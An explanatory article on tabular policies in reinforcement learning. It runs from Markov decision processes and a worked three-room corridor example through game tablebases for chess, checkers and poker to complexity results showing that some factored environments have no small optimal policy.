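# Tabular policies in reinforcement learning: how they are represented, whether they can be learned, and what proofs about them show

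## Policies, tables and Markov decision processes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The rule it follows in choosing actions is its policy, and a tabular policy has a separate entry for every situation the agent can be in. Each entry can change without affecting the others, so a table can represent any behaviour, including the best possible one. But most practical problems have far too many situations for each to have its own entry. Engineers therefore train agents with neural networks and other compact forms, in which one set of numbers determines the action in many situations. Much of the theory of learning agents nevertheless assumes tables, and how much a proof implies for trained agents depends on which property of a table it relies on.

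The usual setting for the theory is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an environment that operations researchers developed in the 1950s. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook in draft, build an MDP from six parts:

- a set of states, the situations the environment can be in;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
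- a reward r(s, a), a number between 0 and 1 that the agent receives for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1;
- a probability distribution over starting states.

The agent begins in some state, takes an action, receives a reward, arrives in a new state, and repeats this indefinitely. In a navigation problem the state might be a location, and in chess the position on the board. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Whether this holds depends on how the states are defined. For a moving ball, for example, a state that includes both position and speed meets the requirement, but position alone is not enough because where the ball goes next also depends on its speed.

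The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite. Since no reward exceeds 1, no return exceeds 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The discount factor γ need not express a preference for early rewards, because it can also be read as the probability that the process continues after each step. The plain sum of rewards up to the stop then has the same average as the discounted return.

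The most general kind of policy takes the whole history of states, actions and rewards and gives a probability for each action. A stationary policy uses only the current state. A deterministic stationary policy picks one action for each state and fits in a table with one row per state. The value V(s) of a policy is its expected return from state s. Its Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

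### A corridor of three rooms

Three rooms stand in a row, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. The agent can go left or right, and walking into an end wall leaves it where it is. It earns a reward of 1 for every step that ends in room 3, including a step into the wall from room 3, and 0 for every other step. The discount factor is 0.9.

An agent that goes right forever from room 3 collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. From room 2 it collects 1 immediately, and the rewards after that are worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the value is 10. From room 1 the first step earns nothing and leads to room 2, so the value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. No policy does better, so the optimal values for rooms 1, 2 and 3 are 9, 10 and 10. The same one-step reasoning gives the Q-table.

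| Room | Q-value of left | Q-value of right | Policy table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 9 | right |
| 2 | 8.1 | 10 | right |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | right |

For example, going left from room 3 earns nothing and leads to room 2, where the optimal value is 10, so the entry is 0.9 × 10 = 9. This is only 1 less than the entry for the better action, because a Q-value in this table assumes optimal behaviour after the first step. The Q-table holds six numbers, and the policy table, in the last column, holds three actions. Choosing the action with the larger number in each row of the Q-table gives the policy table.

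Every entry of the Q-table obeys one rule, the Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′)

In words, the optimal Q-value is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of the best Q-value in each possible next state. For "right" in room 1, this gives 0 + 0.9 × max(8.1, 10) = 9. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a table satisfies the equation in every entry if and only if it is the table of optimal Q-values. To see why no second table can satisfy it, suppose two tables did, and let D be the largest gap between matching entries. The next-state values then differ by at most D, and the discount multiplies that difference by 0.9, so the right-hand sides differ by at most 0.9 × D. Since the right-hand sides equal the entries themselves, D is at most 0.9 × D, which forces D to be zero.

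With two actions in each of three rooms, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 deterministic policies. Their values from each starting room, to two decimal places, are as follows.

| Action in room 1 | Action in room 2 | Action in room 3 | Value from 1 | Value from 2 | Value from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| right | right | left | 4.74 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| right | left | right | 0 | 0 | 10 |
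| right | left | left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| left | right | right | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| left | right | left | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| left | left | right | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| left | left | left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Starting from room 2 or 3, the policy that goes left in room 1 and right elsewhere does as well as any other, since it never reaches room 1. It is still not optimal, because an optimal policy must do at least as well as every other policy from every state. The policy in the top row has the highest value in all three columns.

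### Why one deterministic table is enough

A single policy is best in every column, and this result is not specific to the corridor. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the present state. It is optimal among all policies, including those that choose actions at random or depend on the entire past. Agarwal and colleagues prove this in steps that need little notation.

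By the Markov property, an agent's expected future rewards depend only on its current state s and how it acts from then on. The same plans are available to it whatever its history, since it can always act as though its past had been different. The highest expected return from s, V∗(s), is therefore the same however the agent got there, so remembering its history can't help it do better.

Randomising over actions cannot raise the best expected return an agent can achieve. A randomised policy's expected return is a weighted average of the expected returns of the individual actions, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. The agent therefore loses nothing by picking, in each state, the action with the highest immediate reward plus discounted optimal value of the next state.

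An agent that keeps doing this collects all of V∗, because the part it has yet to collect after t steps is worth at most γᵗ/(1 − γ), which goes to zero as t grows. In the corridor, this bound is below 0.0003 after a hundred steps. A single table of best actions is therefore optimal from every starting state.

The theorem allows more than one optimal policy. If every reward in the corridor were zero, all eight policies would be optimal, and so would any random mixture of them. The theorem also assumes that the process has no deadline. With a fixed number of steps H, the best action can depend on how many steps remain, so the table needs a row for each state at each time. Agarwal and colleagues remark that practitioners rarely use these time-dependent policies, which take up to H times the memory, and often include the time in the state instead.

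### How many policies, and how large a table

With S states and A actions, there are A^S deterministic policies, one factor of A for each state, but a table for one of them needs only S × log₂ A bits. The corridor has 8 deterministic policies, and each takes 3 bits. Ontario Tech University's *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a course lesson, uses the example of a penguin that can try to move in four directions on a 4 × 4 grid of ice. The penguin has 4¹⁶ deterministic policies, about 4.3 billion, but each fits in 16 × 2 = 32 bits. The full Q-table has 64 numbers.

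Because the entries are independent, the best policy can be found without trying all 4.3 billion. One method, policy iteration, computes the Q-values of the current policy and then switches every state to the action with the highest Q-value. In the corridor, suppose the first policy is "left" in all three rooms. Every room then has value 0, but going right earns an immediate 1 in rooms 2 and 3, so those two entries switch. The actions in room 1 are tied, so its entry stays at "left". In the second round, room 2 is worth 10, which makes "right" worth 9 in room 1, and that entry switches too. Policy iteration has found the best of the eight possible policies in two rounds. No round lowers the value of any state, so each state's entry can be improved separately. When states share parameters, a change that improves the entry for room 2 may worsen the one for room 1.

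### Tables of probabilities

A stochastic policy has a probability for each action in each state. Each row must add up to 1, so a row with A actions has A − 1 free numbers. For an agent that goes right nine times in ten, the corridor's table is this:

| Room | Probability of left | Probability of right | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 7.86 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.83 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.92 |

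The occasional wrong step lowers the expected return from every room by a little over 1. A deterministic table is the special case in which each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

Learning algorithms that adjust a policy by small numerical steps often work with the softmax form of the same table. Each state and action has a preference θ(s, a), which can be any real number, and the probabilities follow from the preferences:

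π(a | s) = exp(θ(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(θ(s, a′))

The exponential makes every term positive and the division makes the row add up to 1, so the table stays valid however an algorithm changes the preferences. The probabilities depend only on the differences between preferences within a row. A gap of about 2.2 between "right" and "left" gives the 0.9 above, a gap of 4.6 gives 0.99 and a gap of 6.9 gives 0.999. No finite gap gives exactly 1, so a softmax table can get arbitrarily close to the corridor's optimal policy but never reach it. The form is still tabular, because changing the preferences for room 1 doesn't affect the probabilities in rooms 2 and 3.

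### Where a policy spends its time

A policy fixes how often the agent finds itself in each state, and for many proofs this is a more convenient description than the policy itself. The visit distribution (another name is the occupancy measure) gives each pair of state and action its discounted expected number of visits. In the version that Agarwal and colleagues use, a factor of 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1:

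d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

The value of the policy is then the sum of d(s, a) × r(s, a) over all state-action pairs, divided by 1 − γ. The calculation is short enough to do by hand for the agent that starts in room 1 and always goes right.

| Room and action | When | Discounted visits | d(s, a) | Reward | Visits × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, right | step 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
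| 2, right | step 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3, right | step 2 onwards | 8.1 | 0.81 | 1 | 8.1 |
| Total | | 10 | 1 | | 9 |

The total of 9 is the optimal value of room 1 from the Q-table. The three pairs with "left" have no visits. The visits depend on the policy and the transitions, not the rewards, so if the step from room 2 to room 3 gave a reward of 0.5 instead of 1, we could calculate this policy's new value as 9 − 0.45 = 8.55 without tracing its path again.

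Value is therefore linear in the visits, and doubling a reward doubles its contribution. But value is not linear in the entries of the policy table. If the agent always goes right in rooms 1 and 2 but tosses a fair coin in room 3, its value from room 3 is 6.55. This is below 7.37, the midpoint between the values of always going right in room 3 and always going left there. An entry in the table affects how often the agent returns to use that entry again, so its effects compound.

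In any visit distribution, the discounted visits to a state must equal the arrivals there from the starting distribution and from earlier steps. For room 3 in the table above, the arrivals are 0.9 × (0.09 + 0.81) = 0.81, which equals the room's discounted visits. Agarwal and colleagues state that any non-negative numbers that meet this condition for every state are the visit distribution of some stationary policy. The possible visit distributions thus form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and finding the best policy amounts to maximising a linear function over it. Dividing each d(s, a) by the total for its state recovers the policy in every state the agent has some chance of visiting.

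### When the agent receives only observations

All of this assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation that may fit several states. According to Ontario Tech University, an optimal deterministic, stationary policy is then no longer guaranteed to exist.

Randomness does help in a changed version of the corridor. Every step that ends in the middle room now earns a reward of 1, and the agent observes only "end room" or "middle room". It starts in room 1 or room 3 with equal probability. An agent that could see the room number would alternate between an end and the middle, for a return of 5.26. Without the number, the best deterministic table with one row per observation goes right in an end room and left in the middle (or the mirror image of this). An agent following this table earns 5.26 from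 room 1, but from room 3 it walks into the wall forever and earns nothing, so the average is 2.63. Choosing left or right by a fair coin toss in the end rooms raises the average to 3.45.

Memory helps more, giving an average return of exactly 5. The agent can go right once, and if it still observes "end room", it must be in room 3 and goes left. After that it alternates as it would if it could tell the rooms apart. No table with one row per observation can match this return, because the agent needs to go right the first time it observes "end room" and left the second time.

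A table that allows for such behaviour needs a row for every history of observations and actions. With two observations and two actions, there are up to 8 histories after one step and about 2.1 million after ten. An agent can sometimes compress the history into a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in, but beliefs are continuous and generally don't fit in a finite table either. Another option is to define the state as the history. The Markov property then holds trivially, because the state contains the whole past. Agarwal and colleagues do this in their example of a conversational agent, whose state can be the transcript of the conversation so far. A table for that agent has a row for every possible transcript, and the agent never uses the same row twice in one conversation.

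### Three uses of "tabular"

Researchers use "tabular" to describe stored policies, learning algorithms and theorems, and one of these uses can apply without the others.

A policy is tabular if the program stores an entry for each state and looks it up. The term describes only how the policy is stored, so the entries need not be learned. A person could fill in the corridor's three rows by hand.

A learning algorithm is tabular if each piece of experience changes only the entry it concerns. The standard example is Q-learning, which starts from an arbitrary Q-table and, after each step from s to s′, applies the rule

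Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. Start the corridor's Q-table at zero with α = 0.5. The agent goes right from room 2 and earns 1, and the entry for that pair rises to 0.5. The other five entries remain at zero, among them "right" in room 1, although it leads straight to the room where the agent has just done well. That entry moves only when the agent goes right from room 1, and then it rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Ontario Tech University counts this among the main limits of tabular methods: learning that one state is good carries no information about similar states nearby, so the agent has to visit each of them many times.

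A theorem is tabular if it covers every function from states to actions, or from states to action probabilities, even if no table is stored or updated. The existence theorem above is tabular in this sense. For example, a chess program that computes its moves by search contains no table of positions, but its moves still define a function from positions to actions, so the theorem covers that function. A more exact name for this use of "tabular" is "the unrestricted policy class".

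A small neural network trained on the corridor can have enough parameters to produce all eight deterministic policies, in which case a theorem that requires only the unrestricted class applies to it. A theorem that assumes separate updates does not, because a training step on data from room 2 will usually change the network's output for room 1 as well. A lookup table that treats rooms 1 and 2 as one situation has tabular storage and updates, but it can express only four of the eight policies, so a proof that relies on having all eight available may fail for it. The merger does no harm in this corridor because the optimal policy goes right in both rooms. If the reward were in the middle room, an agent with the merged table could not follow the optimal policy that shuttles between rooms 1 and 2, because that policy goes right in room 1 and left in room 2.

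## How large the table becomes, and the tables that have been built

The corridor's table has three rows because the agent's situation is defined only by which room it is in. If the corridor also has a lamp that can be on or off, the table needs six rows, one for each combination of room and lamp setting. Adding a door that can be open or shut brings the total to twelve. Every further yes-or-no variable doubles the number of rows, and a variable with k possible values multiplies it by k.

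Twenty yes-or-no variables give 2²⁰ states, or 1,048,576. If the agent has four actions, the table needs 2 bits for each state's row, and the whole policy fits in 262 kilobytes. With 100 such variables, the table has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows. A 20-terabyte disk could hold 8 × 10¹³ of them, so the table would fill about 16 quadrillion disks. Richard Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. He encountered it in dynamic programming, which computes optimal values from equations such as the Bellman equation.

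Measured quantities make the table even larger, because it can hold them only after someone divides their ranges into intervals. A robot arm with six joints, each with an angle and a speed, has twelve such quantities. With 100 intervals for each, the table has 10²⁴ rows. Halving the width of the intervals multiplies that by 2¹², or 4,096. The table grows by this factor even if the extra detail never changes the best action, so shorter descriptions of the same policy often exist.

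### Chess, Go and text

Tromp (2025), in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, estimated that number by sampling. He built a numbered set of 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ positions that includes every legal one, and drew two million at random. For each position drawn, he and his helpers found either a game that reaches it or a proof that no game can. About 5.5% were legal, which gives the total in the title with a margin of error below 1%.

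The number of legal Go positions is known exactly. Each of the 361 points on the board is empty, black or white, which allows about 1.7 × 10¹⁷² arrangements. An arrangement is legal if every connected group of stones of one color touches an empty point. On a 2 × 2 board, 57 of the 81 arrangements are legal. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, counted the legal positions on the full board without listing them. They filled the board point by point and put partly filled boards that could be completed in the same ways into one set, so they only had to keep a running count for each set. The total is about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰, and the Chessprogramming wiki's *John Tromp* gives all its digits.

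Even these figures understate the number of rows if a state must meet the Markov requirement. The rules of Go forbid a move that recreates an earlier position, so the legal moves depend on the game so far. Kryukov points out in *Number of Unique Legal Positions (NULP) in chess endgames* that a complete chess state would include enough history to detect repeated positions and a move counter for the rule that declares a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move.

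Text has more states than either game. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats the text in front of a language model as a state. If the model reads up to K tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of T, there are on the order of Tᴷ states. For 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, this gives (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ states. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) argues that the effective number is far smaller because only a few words can sensibly follow any given word. But even if only ten tokens could follow each one, there would still be 10⁵ × 10⁹⁹⁹ = 10¹⁰⁰⁴ states, far too many for a table.

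A table indexed by observation histories grows in the same way. With O possible observations and A possible actions, it can have as many as O × (O × A)ᵗ rows after t steps. For ten observations and four actions, that is about 1.6 × 10¹⁶¹ rows after a hundred steps. A table indexed by state avoids much of this growth when different histories lead to the same state. In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, so there are 7⁶ = 117,649 ways to play the first six moves. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) reports that these lead to only 16,422 different positions.

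### Filling a table backwards

When the rules of a game are known, a program can fill in a table by starting from finished positions, whose results need no calculation. This method is called backward induction, or retrograde analysis in the literature on board games. It is easiest to follow in a small game, such as one where two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile and whoever removes the last counter wins.

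| Counters left | Counters left after each possible move | Result for the player to move | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | loss | none |
| 1 | 0 | win | take one |
| 2 | 1 or 0 | win | take two |
| 3 | 2 or 1 | loss | either |
| 4 | 3 or 2 | win | take one |
| 5 | 4 or 3 | win | take two |
| 6 | 5 or 4 | loss | either |

A player facing an empty pile has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last counter. A position is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a winning one. Each row depends only on rows above it, so one pass from top to bottom fills the table. As in the Bellman equation, the value of a state comes from the values of the states that can follow it, but here the opponent moves next, so a next state that is good for the opponent is bad for the current player.

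Chess pieces can move back and forth, so chess positions have no such order from top to bottom. The program works in rounds instead:

1. List every position with the chosen pieces. Mark each checkmate as a loss for the side to move, and take the results of captures from tables for fewer pieces.
2. Mark as a win every position with a move to a marked loss.
3. Mark as a loss every position that has legal moves, if all of them lead to marked wins.
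4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds no new marks. The remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force a win from them.

The tables also need some measure of distance to the end. A player who knows only which moves preserve a win could shuffle between winning positions forever. If the table also gives the number of moves to checkmate, or to a winning capture or promotion, the player can choose a move that reduces that number.

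Pawns restrict the order in which programmers can build the tables, because a pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes another piece. *Op1*, a post on the chess server Lichess, gives the order for eight-piece positions. Positions without pawns come first, since their captures lead to seven-piece positions with known results. Positions with one pawn come next, since a promotion leads to a position without pawns, and the process continues up to six pawns. Skipping a promotion to save work can produce wrong entries. One ending with a king, rook and three pawns against a king, rook and pawn can be built only after 175 other eight-piece endings.

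### Chess endgames with seven and eight pieces

Chess players call these tables endgame tablebases. Their size depends on the number of pieces on the board, including the two kings. Kryukov counted the legal positions exactly, treating a position, its mirror images and its colour-swapped versions as one.

| Pieces | Legal positions | Growth from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 462 | |
| 3 | 368,079 | 797 times |
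| 4 | 125,246,598 | 340 times |
| 5 | 25,912,594,054 | 207 times |
| 6 | 3,787,154,440,416 | 146 times |
| 7 | 423,836,835,667,331 | 112 times |
| 8 | 38,176,306,877,748,245 | 90 times |

The seven-piece table is complete. Most programs use the Syzygy version, which dates from August 2018. According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, Bojun Guo generated it in five months with a program by Ronald de Man, using two machines, one of which had more than a terabyte of memory. It takes up 18.4 terabytes, about a third of a bit per position. An older commercial set, the Lomonosov tables, takes up 100 terabytes. The Syzygy files contain results and distances rather than moves, so to choose a move, a program looks up the position that each legal move leads to and picks the move with the best result. In one seven-piece position, the losing side can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before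 the winner makes a decisive capture.

Only part of the eight-piece table exists. In February 2026 Lichess put online 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes) of results computed with Marc Bourzutschky. They cover positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until there is a capture, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position with a known result, so the table can leave out all other eight-piece positions without risking a wrong entry. It holds about 5 × 10¹⁴ positions, 1.3% of the eight-piece total, but by Lichess's count it covers about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. At the same storage per position, the full set would take about 5 petabytes, and Lichess considers full eight-piece tables "not on the horizon".

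### Rows that no game will reach

A policy can leave out most of the table and still play perfectly from a given start. In a deterministic environment, each action in a state leads to one certain next state, so a deterministic policy with a fixed start produces a single sequence of states, and optimal play is a list of actions. If the environment with 100 yes-or-no variables and four actions is deterministic and the task ends after 50 steps, the optimal list takes 100 bits (two per action), while the full table has 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows. The list has no actions for states outside this sequence, so one wrong action or a different start can make it useless.

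Chance increases the number of states the agent can reach. If every action could have two outcomes, the same task could end in up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, different states. An opponent has a similar effect, because a strategy needs only one move for each of the player's own turns but a reply to every move the opponent could make. With ten legal moves on every turn, there are 10⁸ ways to play eight half-moves, but only 10⁴ of them can occur once one side has fixed its strategy.

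The computer scientist Victor Allis distinguished between strong and weak solutions of a game. A strong solution gives best play from every legal position. A weak solution gives a strategy that guarantees the best result a player can force from the starting position, so it needs entries only for positions that can arise when the player follows that strategy. Connect Four, which has about 4.5 × 10¹² positions according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026), has a strong solution, while checkers, with 5 × 10²⁰, has only a weak one.

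Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that checkers is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. In work that began in 1989, they computed the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces by working backwards from the end of the game, and stored the results for these 3.9 × 10¹³ positions in 237 gigabytes. They also searched forwards from the opening until every line of play needed for the proof reached one of those positions. Checkers suits this approach because captures are compulsory and the board empties quickly.

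The forward search had to show that each side has a strategy that never loses. This requires only one adequate move in each position where that side is to move, so the search could ignore the alternatives. The team had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 ways to play the first three moves. They estimate that the forward search examined about 10¹⁴ positions. Together with the endgame database, that is about one in every 3.6 million positions that exist. The stored proof contains about ten million positions. When a game runs past the end of a stored line, a program recomputes the continuation, which takes about two minutes per search.

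If the opponent makes a losing mistake, the stored proof may not contain the winning reply, because a proof that checkers is a draw does not need it. The strategy can't lose from the starting position, but after such a mistake it may only draw when it could have won. A theorem that assumes optimal actions in every state therefore might not apply to it. A full table would cover those positions too, but Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10¹⁸ bytes even with excellent compression.

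### A table of probabilities for poker

In a game with hidden cards, a player can't tell some states apart, so those states must share a row of the table. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, computed a nearly perfect strategy for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. The game has 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states, but grouping those that look the same to the player leaves 3.19 × 10¹⁴ rows. Symmetries, such as swapping one suit for another, reduce the number to 1.38 × 10¹³. Each row gives a probability for every available action, because an opponent could exploit a player who always bet the same hands in the same way.

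Ordinary backward induction doesn't work here because the best action depends on which cards the opponent is likely to hold, and that depends on how the opponent would have played earlier in the hand. Bowling and colleagues instead used the CFR+ algorithm, which improves both players' strategies over many rounds. For each action in each row, the program keeps a running total of regret, meaning how much more the player would have earned by taking that action than by following the current strategy. It resets negative totals to zero, then chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total. The two strategies gradually approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

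The calculation is possible because it keeps a total for each row rather than for each complete strategy. Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker with six cards, has only 288 rows but more than 10⁸⁶ deterministic strategies. For the full game, the totals and the strategy would have taken 262 terabytes uncompressed, and compression reduced that to 10.9. The computation ran for 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores and made 1,579 passes through the game.

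The resulting strategy is not exactly optimal. A perfect opponent could win at most 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game from it on average, where the big blind is the unit of stakes. Bowling and colleagues imagined such an opponent playing 200 games an hour, twelve hours a day, for 70 years. Because of luck, even that many games could not establish an edge of up to about one thousandth of a big blind with 95% confidence. By comparison, being the dealer is worth about 88 thousandths.

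### Computed from rules, not learned from experience

None of these tables came from trial and error. The chess and checkers programs applied the known rules to find where each move leads. Each round of the poker calculation was a pass through a game tree in which every branch and the probability of every card were known in advance, although the calculation looks more like learning and *Solving Heads-Up Limit Texas Hold'em* (2015) uses the word "trained" for the program that plays the strategy.

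An agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't have this information, so it has to take actions to find out where they lead. At a million moves a second, it would need more than 13 years to visit every position in the seven-piece chess table, even if it never repeated one.

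## Shorter descriptions of optimal policies and their limits

A policy table for an environment with 100 yes-or-no variables needs about 10³⁰ rows, but a short rule such as "always go right" also gives an action in every state. The environment also needs a short description, because nobody could specify or simulate it by listing its states. However, a short description of the environment does not guarantee a short description of its optimal policy.

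If an environment has a short description, so does an optimal policy for it, because the description and the instruction to act optimally together specify one. But an agent with only this description has to solve the environment before it can act, which may take longer than the age of the universe. It is more useful to ask whether an optimal policy has a description that is short and also gives the action quickly. Environments drawn at random have no short description, and their optimal policies take as many bits to describe as the whole table.

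### Factored MDPs and decision diagrams

A factored MDP describes each state by the values of several variables. For each action, it gives the probabilities of each variable's next value, which depend on only a few of the variables' current values. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2004) gives the example of ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. A transition table needs an entry for each action and pair of states, or about 10.5 million entries (10 × 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰). The factored description needs ten rules, each stating that one coin lands heads with probability 0.5 and the other nine stay as they are.

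The optimal policy can shrink in the same way. Take a machine with a power switch and twenty warning lights, which has 2²¹ states, or about two million. The agent has three actions:

- Running the machine earns 1 if the power is on and every light is off. While it runs, each unlit light comes on with probability 0.01. Without power, nothing happens.
- Flipping the switch turns the power on or off.
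- Repairing the machine turns off all the lights, but works only when the power is off.

Each light's next value depends at most on its current value and the power, so 252 numbers are more than enough to describe the transitions. With a discount factor of 0.9, the optimal actions and values are as follows.

| | Power on | Power off |
|---|---|---|
| No light on | run (6.92) | flip the switch (6.23) |
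| Some light on | flip the switch (5.05) | repair (5.61) |

A decision tree can express this policy by testing one variable at a time. Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt (1995), in *Exploiting Structure in Policy Construction*, developed a method that builds optimal policies in this form without listing every state. Here the tree tests the lights in order until one is on, then tests the power. It needs a separate power test for each of the twenty lights and another for the case where none is lit, so it contains 41 tests and 42 leaves. A decision diagram merges identical branches. It needs only one power test for all the cases with a lit light and another for the case with none, which gives 22 tests and three leaves. A diagram must test the variables in a fixed order, and its size depends on that order. If this one tested the power first, it would need 41 tests.

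An algorithm can also compute the policy in this compressed form. Value iteration starts with a value of zero in every state and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. After one round, the states in which the machine can run have value 1 and the rest have value 0, so two leaves hold all the values. There are three distinct values after the second round and four after the third. From then on, each round updates four groups of states instead of two million individual states.

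*SPUDD* (Hoey, St-Aubin and colleagues, 1999) applied this idea to a factory problem in which an agent must shape, polish, paint and join two objects. The largest version had 28 yes-or-no variables, which give 268 million combinations of values, though some cannot occur. The diagram of its optimal values had 7,431 questions and 238 leaves, and the computation took about four hours on a workstation with one gigabyte of memory. Ordinary value iteration ran out of memory on all but the two smallest versions. On a version with 25 variables, the tree method needed 193,318 questions and the diagram needed 4,711. Hoey and colleagues had not designed these problems to suit diagrams, so the savings are better evidence about practical problems than the savings from the machine above.

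They also tested a worst case, in which the best route passes through all 2ⁿ states like a binary counter. Every state then has a different value, so a diagram of the values needs 2ⁿ leaves. Yet a counter can have a very short policy. Suppose an agent faces a row of n switches and earns a reward only when all of them are on. A switch turns on only if every switch to its right is already on, and those switches then turn off. The agent should always press the rightmost switch that is off, which it can find by checking at most n switches. The values also have a short formula, even though their diagram is so large. The switches form a binary number, and subtracting it from 2ⁿ − 1 gives the number of steps left.

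### Hard to find and hard to store

Theorists use Boolean circuits to rule out every practical kind of short description at once. A circuit takes the bits of the state as input, passes them through AND, OR and NOT gates, and outputs the bits of the action. Its size is the number of gates. Small circuits can represent the same policy as any small decision tree, decision diagram or neural network, so a proof that rules out small circuits rules out all of these. "Small" here means polynomial, so the size grows no faster than some fixed power, such as the cube, of the length of the environment's description.

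Finding a good policy is hard when the MDP is given as a short description. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) shows that no algorithm can compute near-optimal policies for all factored MDPs in polynomial time. The task is easy when the input is a table, partly because the table is so much longer. Running time that is polynomial in the size of the table can be exponential in the size of the factored description.

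This doesn't show that the policy itself is large. Liberatore points out that the answer to the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops) is a single bit, although no general method can find it. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) compares finding an optimal policy with coloring a graph in three colors so that no two connected points match. A valid coloring is short to write down but can be very hard to find. If optimal policies were like this, someone with vast computing power could solve the environment once and hand out a small, fast policy. That isn't possible if the optimal policy has no small circuit.

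### Environments with no small policy

Allender and colleagues proved that some factored MDPs are of this worse kind. They constructed a fixed sequence of MDPs, one for each size n, that otherwise look simple. There are two actions, the next value of each variable depends on at most a constant number of variables, and the reward depends on a single variable. For any polynomials p and q, there are infinitely many n for which no circuit with p(n) gates earns more than 1/q(n) of the optimal expected reward from every starting state. This rules out small circuits even for poor policies, such as those that earn 1/n³ of the optimum.

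The proof assumes that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. P/poly is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-size circuit can solve for each input length, even if nobody knows how to find the circuit. Complexity theorists widely believe the assumption, but nobody has proved it.

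The construction uses a game between two players, Arthur and Merlin. Merlin has unlimited computing power and tries to convince Arthur that the answer to a question is yes. Arthur can toss coins but can do only a polynomial amount of work, so he sends Merlin random challenges and checks the replies. If the answer is yes, Merlin has a strategy that always convinces Arthur. If it is no, Arthur rejects with overwhelming probability whatever Merlin does. Adi Shamir and others had shown that every problem in PSPACE has such a game.

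Allender and colleagues turned the game into an MDP in which the agent plays Merlin:

1. They take a problem in PSPACE that has no small circuits. By the assumption, one exists.
2. The state is the full content of Arthur's memory, including the question. The agent's action is the next bit that Merlin sends, and Arthur's coin tosses supply the randomness. The agent earns a reward if Arthur accepts. Each step of a computation changes memory only locally, so each bit depends on a few neighboring bits and the MDP is factored.
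3. The optimal expected reward is the probability that a perfect Merlin convinces Arthur, which is 1 if the answer is yes and almost 0 if it is no.
4. Suppose a small circuit earned at least 1/q(n) of the optimum from every starting state. Then anyone could answer a question by letting the circuit play against Arthur n × q(n) times and saying yes if Arthur ever accepts. If the true answer is yes, the chance that every game fails is at most e⁻ⁿ. If it is no, Arthur almost certainly rejects every time.
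5. This whole procedure fits in a small circuit, with well-chosen fixed bits in place of the coin tosses. But the problem has no small circuits, so the small policy cannot exist.

The argument works because one MDP handles all questions of the same length, with the question stored in the starting state. A policy that is good from every starting state must therefore answer all of them. For a suitable choice of problem, every small circuit also does very badly from a sizeable share of the starting states. Under a stronger assumption, small circuits can't get within even an exponential factor of the optimum.

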